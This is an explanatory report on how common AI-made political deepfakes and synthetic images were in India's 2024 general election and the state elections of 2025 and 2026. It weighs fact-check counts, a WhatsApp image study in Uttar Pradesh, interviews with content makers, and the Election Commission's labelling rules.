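People who used AI to deceive usually cloned voices. Voice clones made up three-quarters of BOOM's election cases, including a clip of Rahul Gandhi supposedly resigning from Congress. Full video manipulation was less common. One of BOOM's three examples showed Asaduddin Owaisi, the leader of a mainly Muslim party, reciting a Hindu hymn. In the original speech, he was talking about beef exports.

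The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Indian fact-checkers set up in March 2024, had the same experience. People send the unit audio and video they suspect of being AI-made through a WhatsApp tipline. Staff run each file through several detection tools, and if at least three indicate manipulation, they pass it to outside forensic experts. The unit's head, Raina, wrote in *Year of elections* (2024) that during the election it saw fewer deepfakes and more videos with synthetic audio. Many of these videos were cheapfakes apart from the voice. Raina gave no numbers, and the tipline doesn't take still images, so it can't show how common fake images were.

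### Why a share of fact-checks is not prevalence

BOOM's 4.7% is a share of the false claims that BOOM chose to investigate, so it leaves out true content, harmless content and any false claims that BOOM never saw or had no time to check. Logically Facts warns that its editorial criteria may skew its findings. Each fact-check also counts once, whether the claim reached two hundred people or two million.

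It's not clear which way this biases the AI share. Fact-checkers may favour deepfakes because they are new and alarming, which would inflate it. But the count leaves out fakes that nobody recognises, and a voice clone shared in private WhatsApp groups may never reach a journalist. Jadoun, who makes authorised campaign videos, told Rebelo that parties no longer needed a company for unethical work because they could do it themselves with cheap websites. Deceptive fakes therefore leave fewer commercial records than authorised calls do.

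One raw count is much higher. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at Jodhpur built Itisaar, said it had processed about 800 to 1,000 deepfakes in three months. Vatsa had expected 50,000 to 100,000, so the actual number was at most 2% of the expected one. This seems to be the only numerical expectation of a deluge on record, and Vatsa disclosed it only when the campaign was nearly over. But the count includes only files that people sent to one laboratory, and nobody knows how many they didn't send. Daepp and colleagues' interviewees also had the informed but unmeasured impression that deepfakes had been relatively few.

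### What people received on WhatsApp

Chauchard and Garimella collected ordinary messages in Uttar Pradesh, a northern state of more than 220 million people. Their study, published in The International Journal of Press/Politics in 2026, is the best available evidence on how much AI material Indians encountered during the campaign.

The researchers recruited 3,547 people in nine districts who agreed to donate data from their WhatsApp groups. Software on each participant's phone removed identifying details and blurred faces before the researchers received the data. The donations contained about 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from some 6,500 groups between March and July 2024.

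The researchers drew a random 10% of the images, roughly 210,000, and looked for AI-made ones in three steps. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, first discarded the images that looked ordinary. GPT-4o then checked the rest, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 images that the models had flagged. This process identified about 1,500 images, or 0.7% of the sample, as AI-made.

The first filter missed some AI-generated images. To estimate how many, the researchers tested it on images whose origin they knew and checked some of the images it had rejected. The filter caught 98% of test images from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, but only 49% from FLUX.1, whose pictures are more photorealistic. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to about 1.1% of all images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 1.8%.

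Most of the AI images had nothing to do with the election. About two-thirds were what linguists call phatic, such as good-morning greetings, motivational quotes and pictures of gods, which people send to keep in touch rather than to inform. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political and 3.1% partisan, and 84% of the partisan ones favoured the BJP. About 1% contained hate speech. The few misleading images tended to show things like idealised infrastructure or accompany dubious health claims, and were not invented scandals about candidates.

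If the political and partisan categories don't overlap, they add up to 6.8% of AI images. Since AI images were 1.1% of all images, that is 0.075% of the total, or about 7 in every 10,000. Most of those were presumably propaganda or praise, so the number of deceptive ones would be smaller.

This sum assumes that the AI images the filter missed were as harmless as the ones it found. They may not have been, since a forger has good reason to choose a photorealistic generator. But even if every missed image had been political, the total would be only about 0.45% of all images at the central estimate, or 1.15% at the top of the confidence interval. Political AI images could have been common only if the filter missed far more than the researchers' tests suggest.

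### An earlier 1%

A different 1% figure, easily confused with this one, was already circulating in 2024. Chauchard and Garimella gave it in a comment in Nature. Gupta and Mathews cite what seems to be the same study as evidence about the election. They say it covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh and 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages, 1% of which contained AI content.

Those messages almost certainly date from before the campaign. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier draft by Garimella, describes about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. They came from a convenience sample of around 400 people, and fewer than a dozen were AI-made. The totals in the two versions don't match exactly, perhaps because the dataset grew, but the state, the method and the type of message are the same. The early figure therefore shows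 that AI was rare among viral messages six months before the election. The 2026 study is better evidence of whether parties and their supporters turned to AI once the campaign started, because it covers those months and samples ordinary images as well as viral ones.

### What the WhatsApp study could not see

Uttar Pradesh elects 80 of the 543 members of the Lok Sabha, more than any other state, but it is only one state, and mainly Hindi-speaking. The result might have been different in Tamil Nadu, where parties used AI versions of dead leaders in their campaigns. Blurring faces protected people's privacy but may also have hidden the part of a picture where a face swap would be easiest to spot.

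The more serious limit is that the researchers counted only still images. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* used data that appear to come from the same collection in Uttar Pradesh, although the totals differ somewhat. It found that 10.3% of political videos had been forwarded many times, compared with 1.4% of political images. Political material thus travels furthest as video, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much of that video was AI-made.

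The study also excludes voice clones, which were the most common kind of deceptive fake in BOOM's count. A search for AI images would have missed both the Khan video and the Maliwal call. The study provides strong evidence that AI images were rare and mostly harmless, but it doesn't show that cloned voices were equally rare.

### Reach and votes

The known audiences were small by Indian standards. About 642 million people voted, and the two actors' videos had half a million views. Even if each view came from a different voter, that is fewer than one voter in 1,200. The real audience could have been larger, because nobody can count views inside WhatsApp and news coverage spread the clips further. But many of the people who saw the clips in the news would have learned at the same time that they were fake.

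AI content doesn't seem to have spread unusually well either. Chauchard and Garimella found that AI images were less likely than other images to be labelled "forwarded many times". They suggest that the glossy look of AI images puts people off. That explanation may not apply to a scratchy phone recording.

No published study appears to have measured whether deceptive deepfakes changed any votes in this election. Rebelo wrote in May 2024 that it was hard to tell whether they had influenced voters and that finding out would take a longer study. In January 2026 Waghre still described their effect on the election as an open question.

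Low prevalence doesn't rule out serious harm, because a single fake could in principle do more damage than thousands of forgettable ones. Vatsa compared this to cricket, where a bowler has six balls but needs only one good one to take a wicket, though he thought no such fake had appeared in 2024. The Maliwal call probably came closest, because the story was believable, there was no original to compare it with and the vote was only days away. The BJP won all seven of Delhi's seats, but it had also done so in 2014 and 2019.

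## Why there was less deception than predicted, and whether that lasted

Deceptive deepfakes were scarce in 2024, although by then anyone could clone a voice for a few dollars. Researchers and people in the industry have offered three reasons: the people who make political content held back, older tricks worked well enough, or the tools were too poor in Indian languages. Each reason implies something different about later elections. If poor tools were the main obstacle, deceptive deepfakes would become more common as soon as the tools improved, but if content makers held back because they feared prosecution, their restraint could last longer.

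### Fear of prosecution and lost work

The main evidence for restraint comes from Daepp and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. They met the 37 Indian participants in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June 2024, just after voting ended. These participants included fact-checkers, journalists and lawyers, as well as people who made content for a living as political consultants, influencers, advertisers and founders of AI firms.

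Many content makers feared the law. Several founders of AI startups said they had turned down "unethical" requests for legal reasons. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who made authorised campaign videos, thought his business was over after the uproar over the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake in November 2023. He began putting a visible watermark on his work and signed an ethical pledge with other technologists. Others feared for their livelihoods. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing firm, said the industry was so small that he would get no more work if people found him doing something shady.

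Some also saw little point in fooling anyone. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had made an AI image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He thought people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was genuine.

Restraint helps explain why AI scams and sexual deepfakes spread widely while political deepfakes did not. Scammers have less reason to hold back because they are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect. Consistent with this, BOOM counted more AI-made scams than AI-made election fakes in 2024.

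But the content makers were describing their own conduct, some of them under their own names, and a consultant who had forged a rival's speech would be unlikely to tell researchers. The researchers also found participants through referrals, which tend to reach established professionals rather than anonymous operators. The paper acknowledges that legal and reputational risks do little to restrain troll groups and content farms, which can discard an account and start again.

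Suppliers' refusals also show that there was demand for the work they refused. *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024) reports that Jadoun stopped taking political projects after the second phase of polling because of what parties were requesting. In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals had urged parties to promise publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media, but Waghre notes that no party did so. The interviews mostly document restraint by suppliers rather than by parties.

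### Older tricks were enough

It takes minutes to relabel an old video, and recycled footage was far more common than AI in the fact-checks of 2024. Some falsehoods needed no video, and Jacob counted at least three times that Modi himself spread false information, including a misquotation of his predecessor, Manmohan Singh, and misleading claims about the Congress manifesto. Just over half of BOOM's election fact-checks concerned claims that verified social media accounts had shared. During the campaign, the BJP also published conventionally animated videos that demonised Muslims.

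A false video has to reach millions of phones, which was always harder than making one, and the BJP already had a large, established network for spreading material on WhatsApp. AI made fake videos cheaper to produce, but they were already cheap. AI offered more to parties without such a network, though they would still have had trouble getting their fakes seen.

Daepp and colleagues found that campaigns with money could overcome the problem of distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms to post for them and messaging voters directly. Distribution was therefore a bigger barrier for a lone prankster than for a well-funded party.

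If AI deception was marginal only because older tricks were available, it should have stayed marginal even as the tools improved. It would have become common only where AI could do something old footage could not, such as fake a private phone call.

### Tools that struggled with Indian languages

Mayank Vatsa, the Jodhpur researcher who had expected far more deepfakes, told Rebelo that convincing lip-synced video in Hindi and other Indian languages was rare. Most deepfake research had concentrated on English, he said, and training models for Indian languages took money and dedicated teams. Digvijay Singh, co-founder of the detection company Contrails AI, had also expected a "tsunami" of deepfakes. He thought the same people would return with something "much more impactful" once the tools improved.

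Jadoun disagreed about how difficult it was. He said that cloning ten people's voices would cost less than five dollars, and that a website could swap a face into a video in under three minutes. He thought a ten-year-old could have made the fake call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee.

The two men were partly talking about different things. Lip-synced video in Hindi was hard to make and cloned speech was easy, which fits the fact that voice clones predominated among the fakes of 2024. But because cloning speech was easy, poor tools cannot explain why BOOM debunked only nine voice clones in three months. Either most people who could have made them chose not to or had no need to, or the clones spread in private chats where fact-checkers never heard them.

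Waghre argues that the low numbers resulted from limited technology and capacity "rather than restraint". The evidence is how parties acted over the next year and a half, when they had better tools and faced rules that were, in principle, stricter.

### The night before Maharashtra voted

At about 11 p.m. on 19 November 2024, the night before Maharashtra's state assembly election, the BJP's official X account posted four audio clips. BOOM reported that voices resembling those of two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, asked for cash in exchange for bitcoins and promised that nobody would investigate. Fact-checkers agreed that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-made. In *How Deep Did Disinformation Cut in Maharashtra & Jharkhand Polls?*, The Quint judged that all four were.

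A BJP spokesman promoted the clips at a press conference on the morning of the vote. Television channels spread them further. Times Now called the story a "bitcoin bombshell", according to The News Minute's *‘Bitcoin bomb’*. NDTV's headline began "Exposed", although its anchor said the audio was unverified. NDTV republished a fact-check the following day, after voting had ended.

Nobody has shown who made the clips, and the party may have believed them. A man named Patil had told a news agency that somebody had sent him the voice notes. But the posts were still online in January 2026, more than a year after fact-checkers had exposed them, and there was no public sign that the Election Commission had acted. Whoever ran the account evidently did not much fear prosecution or embarrassment.

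The timing of this case fits an observation by Daepp and colleagues that political deepfakes were largely limited to short periods, such as the eve of a vote, when people had little time to check them. Better tools don't explain the case, because cloned audio had already been cheap and easy to make that spring. The case was still unusual, since The Quint fact-checked roughly 18 claims about the state elections in Maharashtra and Jharkhand and only one was audio.

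### AI's share doubles in 2025

BOOM's annual counts are the closest thing to a consistent series because the same newsroom produced them. The 2025 figures come from Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*.

| BOOM's fact-checks | Total | Involving AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All subjects, 2024 | 1,291 | 108 | 8.4% |
| All subjects, 2025 | 1,067 | 219 | 20.5% |
| General election, March to May 2024 | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
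| Bihar state election, 2025 | 77 | At least 9 | At least 11.7% |

The number of AI cases doubled in a year. Their share of BOOM's fact-checks rose faster because the number of other fact-checks fell from 1,183 to 848.

Much of the growth was unrelated to elections. BOOM classed 78 of the AI cases as "slop", meaning low-quality material mass-produced to attract clicks, such as pictures of foreign celebrities at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were part of what BOOM describes as a sustained deepfake campaign against prominent Indians. Much of that material appeared after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025, and 22 of the fakes targeted Indian military leaders.

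Bihar is the more relevant comparison. The nine cases there were deepfakes of political leaders, and Chowdhury also mentions an AI-edited video in which the actor Manoj Bajpayee seemed to endorse a party. So the AI share was at least two and a half times that of the general election. But with so few cases, four fewer would have lowered the share to 6.5%. BOOM may also have become better at recognising AI, or keener to write about it. The figures support a real increase in AI fakes among the falsehoods BOOM investigated, but even in Bihar most of those falsehoods were not AI fakes.

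### The state elections of 2026

In spring 2026, Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry elected new assemblies. The largest reported numbers for AI content came from Assam, where a Netherlands-based group, the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, monitored Facebook and Instagram. It identified 432 AI-generated posts between November 2025 and early April 2026, with more than 45 million views, according to *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026). Some showed the state's Congress leader, Gaurav Gogoi, reciting Pakistan's national anthem or standing beside Pakistan's army chief.

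The foundation rated the posts "very likely" or "likely" to be AI-made, according to Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief*, so some may not have been. One Instagram account, Politooons, drew 40.2 million of the 45.4 million views with 102 posts. The other 330 posts averaged about 16,000 views each. Views also don't measure how many voters saw the posts, since one person can watch many times and people outside Assam can watch too.

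The raw count also doesn't show how common AI was. The Observer Post (2026), a small outlet that gets the foundation's name wrong, reports that analysts studied 2,462 posts, which would make the AI share 17.5%. According to The Quint, another report by the foundation, on an earlier stage of the same campaign, found just over 150 AI posts among 8,635 on X, Facebook and Instagram, or under 2%. The tenfold gap suggests that the share depends heavily on which accounts and posts the foundation chose to examine.

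Some of the posts were threatening but not deceptive. Before the election, the Assam BJP posted and later deleted an AI video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at images of two Muslim men, with the caption "No Mercy". Sarma defended it as "symbolic". In September 2025 the same party unit had shared AI footage of Muslim "infiltrators" in an imagined "Assam without BJP", Alt News (2026) reported. Few viewers would have mistaken either video for a recording of real events, so a count of deceptive deepfakes would miss both.

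Other fakes were meant to deceive, and some were still images, which did not appear among BOOM's 12 AI cases from the general election. Rizwan describes an AI picture of a former BJP MP at a rival party's office, made to look like security camera footage. Two others appeared to show camera crews staging Modi's encounters with ordinary people. These realistic pictures suggest that better tools widened the range of fakes. But people still shared recycled footage, including a video from Bangladesh passed off as police violence in West Bengal.

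Gogoi lost his seat, and the BJP kept Assam. Rizwan concludes that nobody can establish whether AI disinformation contributed to the margin of Gogoi's defeat.

The later elections support Waghre's view of the parties, which had few scruples about synthetic attacks once they could produce them easily. They are weaker evidence about 2024, because parties may have grown bolder after seeing that nobody faced consequences. If so, fear did restrain them in 2024 and then faded. The most plausible account combines the three explanations: poor tools limited synthetic video, old tricks made AI fakes unnecessary for most purposes, and caution held back professionals with reputations to protect.

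### Labels that few people used

The Election Commission issued its first advisory on synthetic media in May 2024, during the general election, after a case in the Delhi High Court. It told parties to remove offending synthetic media within three hours of learning about it, but did not specify how anyone should notify them. In a second advisory, in January 2025, the Commission told parties to label AI material. In a third, in October 2025, it required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area, banned the use of a person's voice or likeness without consent, and told parties to keep records of their synthetic content.

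The government followed with binding rules for platforms, which took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms must label synthetic content and attach traceable metadata to it. They must also remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36 hours. One lawyer called the deadline "practically impossible". According to DW, platforms may remove content before checking whether it is unlawful, since authorities can demand the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law.

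Compliance with the Commission's labelling guidelines was poor where anyone checked. Waghre found that few, if any, of the BJP's divisive AI posts in 2025 followed them. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) identified 19 AI videos about the state elections from January to April 2026. None had a label from the user or the platform, and several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, then Tamil Nadu's ruling party.

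The 19 videos show that large parties ignored the rules, but they can't be used to estimate how often parties complied, because journalists found them by searching for keywords and nobody knows how many labelled videos the parties posted. Some of the 19 were harmless summaries of manifestos. The Commission said it had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts during the 2026 elections, but it did not publish how many were synthetic or who had posted them.

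### Calling real recordings fake

Some politicians have exploited the fear of deepfakes by dismissing real recordings as fakes. DiResta recalls that researchers were already worried about this "liar's dividend" in 2018. The tactic is tempting because a denial takes seconds, while analyzing the recording takes days and may be inconclusive, and supporters have a reason to prefer the denial.

P. Thiagarajan and Dinesh Yadav were not the only people in India who tried to dismiss recordings as fake. Waghre reports that the head of the BJP's IT cell, which runs the party's online campaigning, tried to pass off genuine videos as synthetic. The BJP's official account later published the Maharashtra clips as real.

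No one knows how well such denials work in India. According to a Georgia Tech study cited by The Quint, merely suggesting that something is AI-made can reduce trust in accurate media. But this doesn't show how many Indian voters believed any particular politician's denial, and no one appears to have counted how often politicians made such denials.

### Did the alarm do harm?

Warnings about deepfakes make the liar's dividend larger, because a denial is more believable when officials keep telling people not to trust what they see. Daepp and colleagues also argue that fact-checkers and journalists expected hidden, hostile fakes, so they built detection tools and taught people to spot them, and risked neglecting other uses of AI. One Indian influencer described using ChatGPT to write varied captions for a paid campaign. Identical captions would have alerted fact-checkers that the posts were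 coordinated. A deepfake detector would not catch this, because the text impersonates nobody.

The warnings were useful because they prompted people to prepare. Newsrooms formed the Shakti collective before the 2024 vote partly to catch deepfakes early, according to GIJN. Fact-checkers also set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which predicted in an article for the World Economic Forum (2024) that its lessons would be vital in the coming state elections. That proved correct when the unit helped to expose the Maharashtra clips, which took several detection tools and more than one organisation.

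The alarm may have reduced the number of fakes. Jadoun started watermarking his videos because the Mandanna scandal frightened him, and other content creators mentioned the legal cases at the start of the campaign. If many people reacted this way, predicting a deluge of fakes helped prevent one. This can't be tested, because there was no similar Indian election without the warnings to compare it with.

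On balance, the precautions were worthwhile, but justifying them didn't require exaggerated forecasts. A warning that a few voice clones might appear just before polling day would have been reason enough for the same tipline and detection tools, and it would have been closer to what happened in Delhi in May 2024 and in Maharashtra that November.

### New warnings about 2027

Official forecasts have since grown more dramatic. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026, unnamed intelligence officials warned of deepfakes in the seven state elections due in 2027. One official said that "anti-national elements" normally release five to ten fake videos of political leaders a day, and would try to make at least 100 to 150 a day as the elections approached. They would aim to overwhelm fact-checkers so that some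 of the fakes went unchallenged.

At 150 videos a day, it would take two days to produce about as many AI fakes as BOOM debunked in all of 2025. Cheaper and better tools make such output feasible. But the officials gave no evidence that anyone was planning it, and it isn't clear whether the figure covers one state or all seven. Making that many videos would also be much easier than getting people to watch them.

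The article supports the warning with a statistic that 75% of voters were "exposed to synthetic media" during the 2024 election, but doesn't name the study it came from. That figure and the finding that about 1% of WhatsApp images in Uttar Pradesh were AI-made could both be true. Participants in the WhatsApp study donated an average of about 590 images each over five months, of which six or seven would have been AI-made, and a voter who received even one AI-generated good-morning greeting would count as exposed.
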